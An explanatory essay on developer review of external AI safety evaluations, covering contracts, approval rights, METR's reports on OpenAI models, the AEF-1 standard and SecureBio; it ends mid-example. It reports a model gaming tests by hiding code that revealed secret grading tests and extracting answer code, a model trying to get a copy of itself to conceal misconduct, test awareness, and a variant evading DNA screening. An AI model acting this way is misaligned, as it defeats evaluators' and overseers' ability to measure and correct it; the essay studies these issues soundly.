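# Who controls an outside evaluation of an AI model when the developer reviews the report before publication

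## What evaluators decide and what developers review

In an external evaluation of an AI model, a person or organisation outside the company that built the model tests it or examines the company's claims about its safety. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use external evaluators mostly for their most capable ("frontier") models and for severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The evaluators include the research organisations METR and Apollo Research, the biosecurity group SecureBio, the security firm Irregular, and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

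Much of this testing happens before a model's release, so the evaluator depends on the developer for the model and often for internal documents. The developer supplies these under a contract, which often lets it read the evaluator's report before the public does. This pre-publication review can give the developer anything from a chance to point out mistakes to a right to stop publication, and outsiders can seldom tell which applies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that developers usually grant access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the result. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, make the stronger claim that frontier companies largely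 control the whole process, from the choice of tester to the interpretation of the results. Both papers generalise about the industry, and control varies a good deal from one stage of an evaluation to the next.

### From the contract to the draft

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in a month and wants an outside team to test whether the model could carry out cyberattacks.

At the contract stage, the developer picks the team, and the team can negotiate, decline the fee or walk away. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers payment to all its assessors, that some decline it, and that no payment depends on the results. Google DeepMind gave a similar assurance in the company survey for *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies. Such a rule excludes payment for favorable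 results, but evaluators may still hope for another contract. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) warns that this hope can lead them to soften their findings. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators may also fear losing access, which matters even to a team that takes no money.

Next the parties settle the scope of the evaluation, which covers the questions, period, systems and records that evaluators may examine. The evaluators can propose a scope, but the developer can leave things out. It might exclude the version of the model that its own staff already use, and an accurate report on the rest could then falsely reassure readers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the parties agree on access rights before work begins, so that the developer cannot reduce them once the findings look bad. But terms that are too strict stop evaluators from following up on something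 unexpected, while developers worry that evaluators will go beyond the agreed review. Kalkar and colleagues would send disputes over scope to a neutral arbiter and require a company that objects to a request to propose an alternative.

A developer's choice of scope sometimes also determines the evaluator's role. For its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI ran its own experiments on how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it to cause harm, and asked outside assessors to criticise the methods and results. This was a useful check, but a different one from an independent test. OpenAI argued that few outsiders had the infrastructure to run such experiments. The assessors' advice changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations.

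Access determines how much the evaluator can find within the scope. At the lowest level, the evaluator gets the same product as the public. At higher levels, the developer may switch off the safety filters or provide a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, including harmful ones. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it gave outside testers of GPT-5.5 helpful-only access, along with the model's written reasoning where they needed it. Google DeepMind reported access without filters for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At both companies, the longest continuous access before release lasted between two and three weeks, with a cap on the number of queries. The evaluator decides how to use that time but cannot extend it, and not finding a dangerous ability in so short a period is weak evidence that the model lacks it. If the developer keeps the evaluator's prompts, it can also learn the test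 and prepare future models for it.

Evaluators usually have the most freedom over method. Our team would write its own hacking tasks, choose the tools the model may use and decide how to score it. The developer can still influence these choices by giving advice. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the company gives evaluators guidance on drawing out a model's best performance and asks those who measure capabilities to include a baseline run in Codex, its own coding agent. Such guidance has a good technical basis. When the UK AI Security Institute raised a model's budget in a simulated network from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. Advice of this kind tends to make a model look more dangerous, so the developer's influence on the method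 does not always work in its favor, although a tight cap on queries tends to make the model look less dangerous.

The next steps are to analyse the logs to produce figures and to interpret those figures. Small decisions at these stages can change a headline result substantially, so whoever makes them controls the finding. For example, METR estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a human would need. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours, but this fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the runs and discounted successes the model had achieved by exploiting shortcuts.

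An evaluator can choose every method and still not control the conclusion. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes this arrangement for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The outside testers chose their own methods, then handed over their analyses and raw data. Google DeepMind's internal experts rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. Full analytic autonomy means that the evaluator controls the methods, analysis, interpretation and write-up.

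An outside evaluation often produces both a report by the evaluator and a summary in the developer's system card or model card, the document that a company publishes about a model and its tests. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has the final say over its system cards, though it shows evaluators the summaries beforehand so that they can check the facts. Google DeepMind also keeps the final say and reported only summaries of its own. Anthropic reported that it writes a summary and that evaluators may also publish independently after it reviews their text and possibly redacts it by removing or paraphrasing material.

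### Four kinds of review

Our team has drafted a report in which we conclude that the model broke into a simulated company network without human help. The developer may read the draft for four purposes.

- In a factual review the developer may point out errors but cannot require changes. Example: the developer says that the draft names the wrong version of the model, and the team checks its logs and corrects the name.
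- In a confidentiality review the developer looks only for confidential business information, such as trade secrets, whose release would harm it commercially. Example: the team deletes a sentence that reveals how many chips the developer used for training.
- A review for hazardous information looks for details that could help someone cause serious harm, whoever owns them. Example: the team replaces the exact prompts that defeated the model's safeguards with a general description of the technique.
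- An approval right lets the developer refuse publication of all or part of the report. Example: the developer forbids the sentence about the break-in, and the contract obliges the team to leave it out.

The first three differ in what the developer may object to. An approval right determines who prevails when the developer and the evaluator disagree, and a developer can combine it with any of the other three. OpenAI, for instance, says it reviews and approves outside publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Those two purposes are narrow, but the power to approve is broad.

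In practice, even review for narrow purposes can be hard to separate from attempts to influence the conclusions. If the developer comments that the test network lacked the defences of a real company, the comment may be true and may also be an attempt to talk the team out of its conclusion. A team with final say over the report can add the fact and keep the conclusion. Hazardous information is a harder problem, because the most convincing evidence that a model is dangerous may itself be dangerous to publish. The Future of Life Institute observes that companies may cite such hazards to limit transparency. The developer has no special claim to judge these hazards, since biosecurity specialists may know better than an AI company which laboratory details would help an attacker.

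### Why deeper access brings more review

A non-disclosure agreement is a contract in which one party promises to keep secret what the other shows it. OpenAI says its assessors sign these agreements so that it can share non-public information with them. Without one, our team would have to test the public product after release, as any customer could. It would then not have to show anyone a draft, but companies often block such testing through their terms of service or suspend the researchers' accounts. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Stanford HAI, 2025) examined seven major developers and found that none fully protected outside researchers who test their systems in good faith.

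Once an agreement is in place, the more access evaluators have, the more of their report the developer can review. If the team reports that the public model solved 12 of 20 tasks, nothing in that sentence came from the developer in confidence. If the 12 successes came from an unreleased helpful-only model, even the score is confidential information. If the team adds that the model had noticed it was under test, the proof is in written reasoning that only the developer could supply. And if the team concludes that managers ignored an earlier warning, the whole finding depends on internal records. Better evidence therefore gives the developer more grounds to object. The problem is greatest in embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the company with access to its staff and files.

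### The case for review and the case for limits

The fullest joint account of the developers' position is *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. It holds that outside assessors should get only the minimum information they need, and that developers must protect intellectual property such as training data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Assessors should sign confidentiality agreements and show that they can handle sensitive data before they receive any. Detailed documents about safeguards could help people get around them. The report adds that outside methods vary in quality, which is a fair reason to let the developer check the facts. Brundage and colleagues also mention legal limits, such as privacy law and export controls. Another reason for review before publication is that nobody can take back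 a leaked secret, while a delayed report can still be published.

These are good reasons to remove particular information, but not to control a conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum itself lists independent judgement as a mark of an effective assessment and asks for protocols for sharing findings while protecting proprietary information. It does not address who should decide when a developer and an assessor disagree about a passage.

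Evaluators want limits on developer review because their reports are of little use if readers suspect that the company influenced the findings. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR and Apollo Research, would give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors but bar them from unduly influencing the conclusions. The public could get a redacted version of the report, while the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, gets the full one. Kalkar and colleagues argue that confidentiality must not let a company suppress material findings. They want reports to state which requested information the evaluator never received, and they would accept "insufficient evidence" as a valid result so that a company gains nothing by withholding records. A company could respond to a finding it disputes, and any unresolved dispute would stay on the record, which gives the company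 a remedy for unfair findings without giving it a veto.

A contract can separate what evaluators decide from what developers review. Bogen describes an academic audit of pymetrics, a company that sold AI hiring tests. The contract let pymetrics edit the results or limit their circulation only to protect proprietary information, and it did not count the audit's findings as proprietary. The researchers published the contract, and pymetrics paid their university before the researchers delivered any results. Other scholars still criticised the arrangement as a conflict of interest. HireVue, another hiring company, required readers to accept a legal agreement before seeing its audit report, and the report did not disclose how much HireVue had influenced the account of the findings.

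### What readers see after release

At release, the developer can influence when findings are published as well as whether they are. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators may publish freely about tests they run on a released model but need OpenAI's approval to publish results from before release. A finding held until after launch can no longer inform the decision to launch. Some findings also stay private because the evaluator wants them to, as with certain government tests.

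Blocking unfavourable reports can mislead readers about how common they are, even if every published report is accurate and every evaluator is free to reach its own conclusions. Suppose 30 of 100 evaluations are unfavourable, and developers block 20 of those but none of the favourable ones. Readers then see 80 reports, of which 10, or 12.5%, are unfavourable, while the true share is 30%. In general, if *U* of *N* evaluations are unfavourable and developers block only *B* of those, the share readers see is (*U* − *B*)/(*N* − *B*).

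Now suppose that every evaluator publicly announces the evaluation before anyone knows the result. Readers still get 80 reports, but they know that 20 are missing. The true share of unfavourable results would be 10% if all 20 were favourable and 30% if all were unfavourable. A reader who suspects that developers seldom block good news will lean towards the higher figure. But a missing report doesn't prove that the developer blocked it, because teams also run out of time and governments keep secrets. If five favourable reports also go unpublished for these reasons, 25 are missing and the range widens to 10–35%. A public list is therefore more informative if it gives a reason for each report that never appeared.

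This check does not detect softened wording. Suppose developers let every report be published but secure changes to the same 20 reports, so that "broke into the network without human help" becomes "showed some relevant skills under favourable conditions". All 100 reports appear and the list has no gaps, yet readers count only 10 unfavourable reports, or 10%, which is a lower share than if the developers had blocked the 20 reports. A reader would need the draft to detect the changes, and the evaluator has usually promised to keep its contents secret.

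Two precautions partly help. Bogen recommends that evaluators define before a test what result would be concerning, which makes a bad result harder to play down with mild wording. An evaluator can also publish a redaction statement, which tells readers whether redactions removed anything important to the conclusions. In a statement that OpenAI quoted to the Future of Life Institute, METR went further and said it had not changed its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the company's review. Such a statement covers only the review, so readers cannot tell from it whether an evaluator had already softened the draft with the next contract in mind.

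## OpenAI's approval right and METR's model reports

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm by acting on their own. It began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, and announced its current name and independence in December 2023. METR lists 15 model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. It did 12 of them in partnership with a developer, including all those of OpenAI and Anthropic models. It did the other three, on models from DeepSeek and Qwen, without any company taking part.

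METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free model access and tokens, which it also uses for research and engineering. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. In August 2026, it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. METR does need access from OpenAI, which sets the terms of that access by contract.

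### The published contract terms

On 19 November 2025, OpenAI published what it called illustrative excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. The excerpts probably come from more than one agreement, because the tester is a "Supplier" in some and a "Researcher" or "Receiving Party" in others. Any given evaluator may therefore not have signed all of them. METR describes its own contract only as a standard non-disclosure agreement.

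The publication clause lets the evaluator make non-commercial use of its "work product", meaning what it creates or discovers during the work, for research, academic publication and education. The evaluator must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information unless OpenAI has agreed in writing beforehand. It must also submit the text to OpenAI and get written approval before any publication or disclosure.

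This last condition is an approval right. The excerpt lists no grounds on which OpenAI may refuse approval and sets no deadline for its answer. OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published wording does not limit its review to those two purposes.

The clause also leaves open who owns the evaluator's work product. Depending on the agreement, either the evaluator keeps the right to use it or OpenAI "licenses back" that right. The second arrangement implies that OpenAI owns the work product and lets the evaluator use it.

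The definition of confidential information matters as much as the approval right. In the publication clause, the term includes OpenAI's non-public models, their outputs, and any work product the evaluator created or discovered by using them. A finding about an unreleased model is therefore OpenAI's confidential information. A separate confidentiality clause is broader, covering the evaluator's work product without specifying which model it came from. The pymetrics contract, by contrast, did not treat findings as proprietary.

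The same confidentiality clause covers the terms of the agreement, so an evaluator bound by it could not simply publish its contract to show readers how much freedom it had. The public can read these excerpts because OpenAI chose to release them.

A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the evaluator's proposed publication date. So if a team tests a model three weeks before launch, its results are confidential until launch day, after which results from the released version no longer fall under the definition. But OpenAI applies the definition separately to each version and snapshot. It may never release an early snapshot or a helpful-only version, so results from those can stay confidential long after the product is on sale.

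OpenAI says the duty of secrecy ends two years after it discloses the information, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is commercially valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes care to protect, and it can last indefinitely. It is unclear whether a finding about a model's dangerous behaviour could qualify. Even without the exception, two years is a long time in this industry. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol in less than eleven months.

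What an evaluator could publish without asking depends on which passage binds it.

| Material | Under the publication clause | Under the passage on when secrecy ends |
|---|---|---|
| Non-commercial research results from a model the public can use | Needs written approval | Needs no permission |
| Results from a version OpenAI never released | Needs written approval and counts as confidential | Needs written approval for the first two years |
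| Internal information less than two years old | Needs written permission | Needs written approval |
| Internal information more than two years old | Needs written permission, with no time limit in the excerpt | Needs no permission unless it is a trade secret |

There are a few further exceptions, but none would help a team that wanted to warn the public quickly about an unreleased model. The evaluator may use information that has become public through no fault of its own, that it already had, that it rightfully got from someone else, or that its staff developed without access to OpenAI's confidential information. It may also disclose what a law or court order requires, provided that it tries to limit the disclosure and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

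### METR's note on independence

METR discloses OpenAI's approval right in a "note on independence" attached to its reports on GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026). The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report came out on the same day as OpenAI's contract excerpts. In that report's note, METR wrote that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the post because METR had received sensitive information.

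According to a footnote in METR's note, METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the review was a check for confidential information and intellectual property, and that OpenAI was not approving conclusions about safety or risk. METR added that the review had not led it to change its conclusions, takeaways or tone, or to make any other changes it considered problematic. But METR wrote that the contract would have given OpenAI the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. For that reason, it told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability" that the public could rely on.

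Legal staff are an obvious choice for a confidentiality check. The need for a communications team to approve a technical report is harder to explain, since its job is to manage the company's public image. It may only have been coordinating the release date, but METR doesn't explain the team's role.

Seven months later, METR used almost the same words for GPT-5.6 Sol, with two small changes. It no longer called the arrangement a pilot. It also said it could freely publish the parts of the evaluation that depended only on "information that is now public", where it had earlier written "access that is now public". The older phrase suggests that once anyone can use a model, METR may publish whatever it learned through the same kind of use. The newer one could be narrower, because a test result is not public information until somebody publishes it. METR may have meant nothing by the change, but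 readers cannot tell from the footnote alone.

The GPT-5.6 Sol report is the latest on an OpenAI model in METR's list of model evaluations. The only later entry, from September 2026, covers Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Since the Sol report, METR has published other work on OpenAI, including a study of the Hugging Face security incident and, in October, a test of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. According to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, OpenAI received a 61-page report on the October test, while the public got a broad summary. METR and its partner Redwood Research gave OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information and, unlike in some earlier evaluations, could not independently disclose the redactions. They did publish that they had found several new vulnerabilities.

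### The redactions in the GPT-5 report

For GPT-5, readers know what kinds of material METR took out. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed them in reply to a question on the forum LessWrong:

- further details and specific wording from an "assurance checklist"
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI on 1 August, six days before the model's release

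Sato wrote that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a public report not meant as formal oversight.

The checklist contains METR's questions to OpenAI about matters METR could not test from outside. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) summarises some of the answers. OpenAI stated, for example, that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's main results. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says these answers increased METR's confidence that its measurements were not misleading. METR's conclusions therefore rested partly on statements whose exact wording the public has not seen. The wording matters because a statement that rules out direct training pressure, for instance, leaves room for indirect pressure.

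The reasoning extracts are also relevant to the conclusions. METR ran an automated monitor over 789 of the model's runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly on a test). People who read some of the reasoning found that the model sometimes thought about being tested and changed its approach accordingly. In one case it correctly identified the METR task it was working on. OpenAI printed a line from that run in the system card, but longer extracts would have let outsiders judge how much such awareness might have distorted the results. OpenAI has a plausible commercial reason to withhold them, since competitors could study how its model reasons.

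So redaction can leave a conclusion intact and still make it harder to check. Sato's statement covers only whether METR changed its mind or its wording, so readers can't learn from it whether they would have drawn the same conclusion from the full evidence.

METR dealt with this problem more openly in its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report. It printed a table of OpenAI's assurances, called the table an accurate summary, and warned that it had not independently verified the assurances and was assuming they were true. One entry records only that OpenAI had shared confidential information related to METR's assumptions. The assumptions concerned a forecast of how capable OpenAI's models might become within six months. METR had to guess how long before release OpenAI might have had a similarly capable model in internal use, and OpenAI had not yet told it anything on the subject when it chose 60 days. It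 later received confidential information that made it more confident in its final upper bound, a time horizon of 20 hours. Readers cannot see that information, but they can see that METR chose the 60-day figure without it, which is a useful precaution that doesn't require the developer to make anything confidential public.

### Three time horizons from the same runs

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR first estimates how long each task in its collection takes a person, mostly by timing human contractors. It then has the model attempt the tasks and fits a curve to the successes and failures. If *t* is the time a person needs for a task, the model's estimated chance of success is

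*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *h* is the time horizon and *β* sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is exactly one half. A horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. It may finish much sooner, or fail tasks that a person would find quick.

The estimate depends on what counts as a success. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In some intermediate submissions, it hid code that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to grade its work. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

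METR calculated the horizon in three ways from the same data:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The lowest figure is about a day and a half of human work and the highest is nearly seven 40-hour weeks.

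To see how the gap arises, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks once each. It solves two and fails two without cheating, and cheats on the other six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if cheating counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator discards the six attempts, which leaves two successes in four. A curve fitted with cheating counted as failure drops below 50% at much shorter tasks than one fitted with cheating counted as success.

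The standard method counts cheating as failure because a model that copies the answer has not shown that it can do the work. But the model might have managed the work had cheating been impossible, so this method may understate its ability. Counting cheating as success generously assumes that the model would always have managed, although someone worried about what a model can achieve by any means might want that figure. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions but loses evidence. In this case it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative, which is why the upper limit is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

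METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a collection of 228 tasks, only 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. METR said the figure above 270 hours was well beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably. It also said that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats. It did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, including the one from its own standard method.

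The decision about how to count cheating runs had mattered much less a few months earlier. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and METR staff confirmed 14 of them. Counting those 14 as failures reduced the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes, and METR said the difference would not change its conclusions. The same kind of correction roughly halved the estimate for GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest.

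Suppose OpenAI had wanted only the lowest figure published. The sentence "GPT-5.6 Sol has a time horizon of 11.3 hours under METR's standard method" is true, but a reader who saw only that would badly misjudge how much METR knew. A review for factual errors would not justify removing the other two figures, because they contain none. A confidentiality review would not normally justify it either, since the other figures reveal no trade secret to a reader who knows the first. But OpenAI's published terms treat results from an unreleased version as confidential in themselves, and a right of approval would let OpenAI keep the figures out of the report without needing a reason.

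Four weeks before METR's report, OpenAI had recommended that evaluators show which apparent successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that judgment. METR's report largely followed this advice, and OpenAI approved the report. A developer may have its own reasons to want a report to show the uncertainty, because a reader who sees only "over 270 hours" might conclude that the model is far more dangerous than anyone has shown.

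METR had no usable figure of its own, so it based its conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems at software and research tasks, would not enable fully automated AI research, and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. This conclusion may well be right, but METR relied most on the company's evidence where its own test had failed, and OpenAI could legally have blocked any part of the conclusion that depended on non-public scores.

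OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR called it reassuring that OpenAI had detected this behaviour, because a company that catches and reports overt misconduct would probably catch something worse. The same incidents could also be read as a reason for alarm. METR then gave an argument against its own reading. If later models misbehave less, they may only have learned to avoid detection, and evaluators could not tell the difference from pre-release tests without deep access to internal systems. A reviewer who wanted a calmer report could have cut this counterargument without changing any facts.

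### How far the informal understanding can be trusted

METR defends these terms because they let developers share technical details with it in confidence, and it thinks developers can very reasonably check a report for accidental leaks. The benefits are visible in the GPT-5 evaluation, which METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* was more meaningful than those of past models because of greater access and better methods. METR also argues that evaluators and companies can try out methods more easily without the friction of a formal oversight relationship.

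The published reports give this defence some support, because they show that OpenAI did not use its approval right to remove everything awkward. It let METR report an unusually high rate of cheating, describe attempts at concealment that METR could have learned about only from OpenAI, and explain the limits of testing before release. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI also recorded METR's complaint that it received access after the best time to act on any serious risks it might have found, because some of those risks arise while a model is still in internal use.

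On the main question, however, all three reports were favourable to OpenAI. METR found catastrophic risk from GPT-5 unlikely, called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement, and placed GPT-5.6 Sol below the critical threshold. The public record therefore contains no case in which METR concluded that an OpenAI model was too dangerous to release and OpenAI had to decide whether to let METR publish that conclusion. In such a case, the informal understanding would matter most and OpenAI would have the strongest reason to rely on the contract instead. The public record would look the same if OpenAI had blocked such a report.

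METR's list of evaluations can't settle the matter either, because METR evidently does some work that doesn't lead to a listed report. For example, OpenAI has cited METR's measurement of GPT-5.4, but the list has no entry for that model.

OpenAI's approval covered the whole post, including the footnote in which METR says that the review changed nothing important. OpenAI deserves credit for approving a passage that tells the public not to rely on the arrangement. Still, the main evidence that the review was harmless had to pass through that same review. The statement is credible because of METR's reputation and because METR has made it repeatedly. If a future report came out without it, people who follow these evaluations would notice, and METR could refuse to work with OpenAI again. Those are real deterrents, but they depend on METR being willing to lose its access.

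METR said in an earlier statement, quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and did not claim to provide meaningful oversight. The warning in its notes on OpenAI continues that position and, on the evidence so far, is correct. METR's reports are good evidence about the models they cover, because METR explains its reasoning and has published findings unflattering to OpenAI. But readers have much less reason to assume that they would hear about a finding OpenAI badly wanted to keep quiet.

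OpenAI could reduce that doubt by writing the informal understanding into the contract. It has since done something close to this with another evaluator, Apollo Research. The terms for Apollo's November 2026 assessment, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI ask for confidential information to be redacted, but not for a finding to be redacted simply because it is unfavourable.

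## The AEF-1 standard and SecureBio's own reports

The redaction rule in Apollo's terms covers one assessment by one evaluator. AEF-1 is evaluators' attempt to agree on similar conditions for the whole field. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, produced the standard in 2025 under the title *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*.

### Who wrote it and who follows it

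The standard's first author is Conrad Stosz, a former acting director of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Stosz chairs the Forum and is head of governance at Transluce, a non-profit research lab. SecureBio helped develop the standard, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) records that METR staff also contributed. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) counts twelve member organisations in the Forum and criticises many members' close ties to the AI industry and to a small group of funders.

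In its September 2026 open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum pointed to Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters of AEF-1. All three are evaluators that helped write the standard. The letter names no developer that has accepted it. Developers have promised something vaguer. NPR reported that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document that month which included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

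An evaluator can adopt AEF-1 on its own but needs the developer's cooperation to meet it. For instance, the evaluator can promise to disclose its funding, but only the developer can give it access to an unreleased model.

### Minimum conditions and further demands

No law requires anyone to follow AEF-1. An evaluator that adopts it uses a checklist to report whether a particular evaluation met its conditions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main ones. The evaluator needs at least open-ended query access, which lets it put its own questions to the model. Access to the model's internal workings is ideal but not required. The evaluator also needs enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time, and autonomy over the scope, the methods and how the results are presented.

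The Forum's letter is more demanding, but it covers only embedded assessments and is a request to developers. The table's AEF-1 entry on sensitive information is based on SecureBio's account of how it meets the standard.

| Subject | Minimum under AEF-1 | Request in the Forum's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Open-ended queries, with enough computing power and time | Access equal to that of the developer's highly privileged employees |
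| Conflicts of interest | No control by the developer, and disclosure of potential conflicts | No ownership or governance by frontier developers, and no other significant business with them |
| Analytic autonomy | Control of scope, methods and presentation | Full editorial control and protection from retaliation |
| Transparency | Disclosure of methods and results | Disclosure of methods, findings, access and the wider terms of the evaluation |
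| Sensitive information | Limited withholding, with a statement of any effect on the conclusions | A time-limited redaction process on listed grounds only |

The grounds listed in the AI Evaluator Forum letter are critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety. Damage to the developer's reputation is not among them. The word "critical" also sets a higher bar than OpenAI's published terms, which treat any result from an unreleased model as confidential.

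AEF-1 handles conflicts of interest mostly through disclosure. The developer must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator", and the evaluator must disclose other potential conflicts. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the checklist asks about too few conflicts. One question is whether anyone on the evaluation simultaneously works for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. AEF-1 also does not expressly stop a competitor from controlling the evaluator, although the evaluator would have to disclose the competitor's equity stake.

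An evaluator who hopes for a job with the developer may soften a draft, as may one who hopes for another contract. The general duty to disclose potential conflicts is wide enough to cover a job offer, so a careful evaluator would report one anyway. In one of Bak-Coleman's examples, an evaluator who worked on an assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. The checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No", but Bak-Coleman cites the assessment's own disclosures as the source for the job talks. The general duty was less effective in another example. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed OpenAI among others, credits someone who had recently left OpenAI for METR, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention the move. A specific question about recent employers would probably have led METR to disclose it there.

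AEF-1 also assumes that the evaluator has enough access to carry out an assessment. Adan and colleagues point out that the organisations that drafted standards like this one mostly already had the necessary infrastructure. They describe a 2025 exercise in which several governments' AI safety institutes tested AI agents together. Kenya's institute designed new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no record that it ran any models itself, and the other institutes scored its tasks with their own tools. Kenya's institute therefore had some control over the tasks but very little over the scoring. It is unclear from the records whether it chose this role.

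### How SecureBio applies the standard

SecureBio tests whether AI models could help someone cause biological harm. It has published the rules it follows in every model assessment, most of them as examples of how it meets the AEF-1 standard. SecureBio chooses the methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and write-up of its public reports. It shows the developer the report before publication so that the developer can identify confidential business information for redaction. Developers may not redact results to conceal performance or unfavourable findings. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

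These rules describe a confidentiality review without an approval right. The developer identifies a passage and SecureBio removes it, which implies that SecureBio can also refuse. But SecureBio controls only its own reports. OpenAI still has the final say over what it writes about SecureBio's tests in its system cards. SecureBio therefore publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's to prevent its findings from being taken out of context. It limits this commitment to results "where public disclosure is appropriate", which leaves it some discretion not to publish.

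SecureBio also withholds some test information from developers. It holds back some tasks entirely, and for other private tests it doesn't share the solutions or scoring information. It reports overall scores so that a developer can't train a model to do well on particular tasks. Withholding answers and scoring information makes factual review harder, because a developer that suspects SecureBio marked a correct answer as wrong can't check the answer key. It has to trust the evaluator, as readers do.

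The GPT-5.5 report shows what readers gain from separate publication. SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints (versions of the model saved during its development) from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the filter for biological content switched off, and compared them with leading models from other developers. On tests of expert knowledge in biology and biosecurity, the model ranked first or among the top few and outscored every human expert. It also did well on tasks that required it to act as an agent, but SecureBio considered those results less conclusive. Readers can see from the dates that SecureBio had about a week, well short of the longest access that OpenAI gave any evaluator.

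OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card summarizes SecureBio's evaluation in a separate section less than a page long. A summary that short leaves out most of the detail, and OpenAI chose what to keep. Readers can check the summary only because SecureBio's report is also public.

SecureBio did the same for the next model. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a "railfree" variant, apparently one without the usual safeguards. The variant found a way to evade some DNA synthesis screening systems, which companies use to check orders before they manufacture the DNA, though SecureBio thought the method would be inconvenient for a criminal to use in practice. The finding is unwelcome for OpenAI and concerns a version that customers presumably never receive, so either OpenAI approved its publication or SecureBio works under terms different from those OpenAI has published.

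### A draft with three contested passages

Suppose a team that follows SecureBio's rules has tested an unreleased model for biological risk. It sends the developer a draft that contains these passages:

- "The model has 3 trillion parameters."
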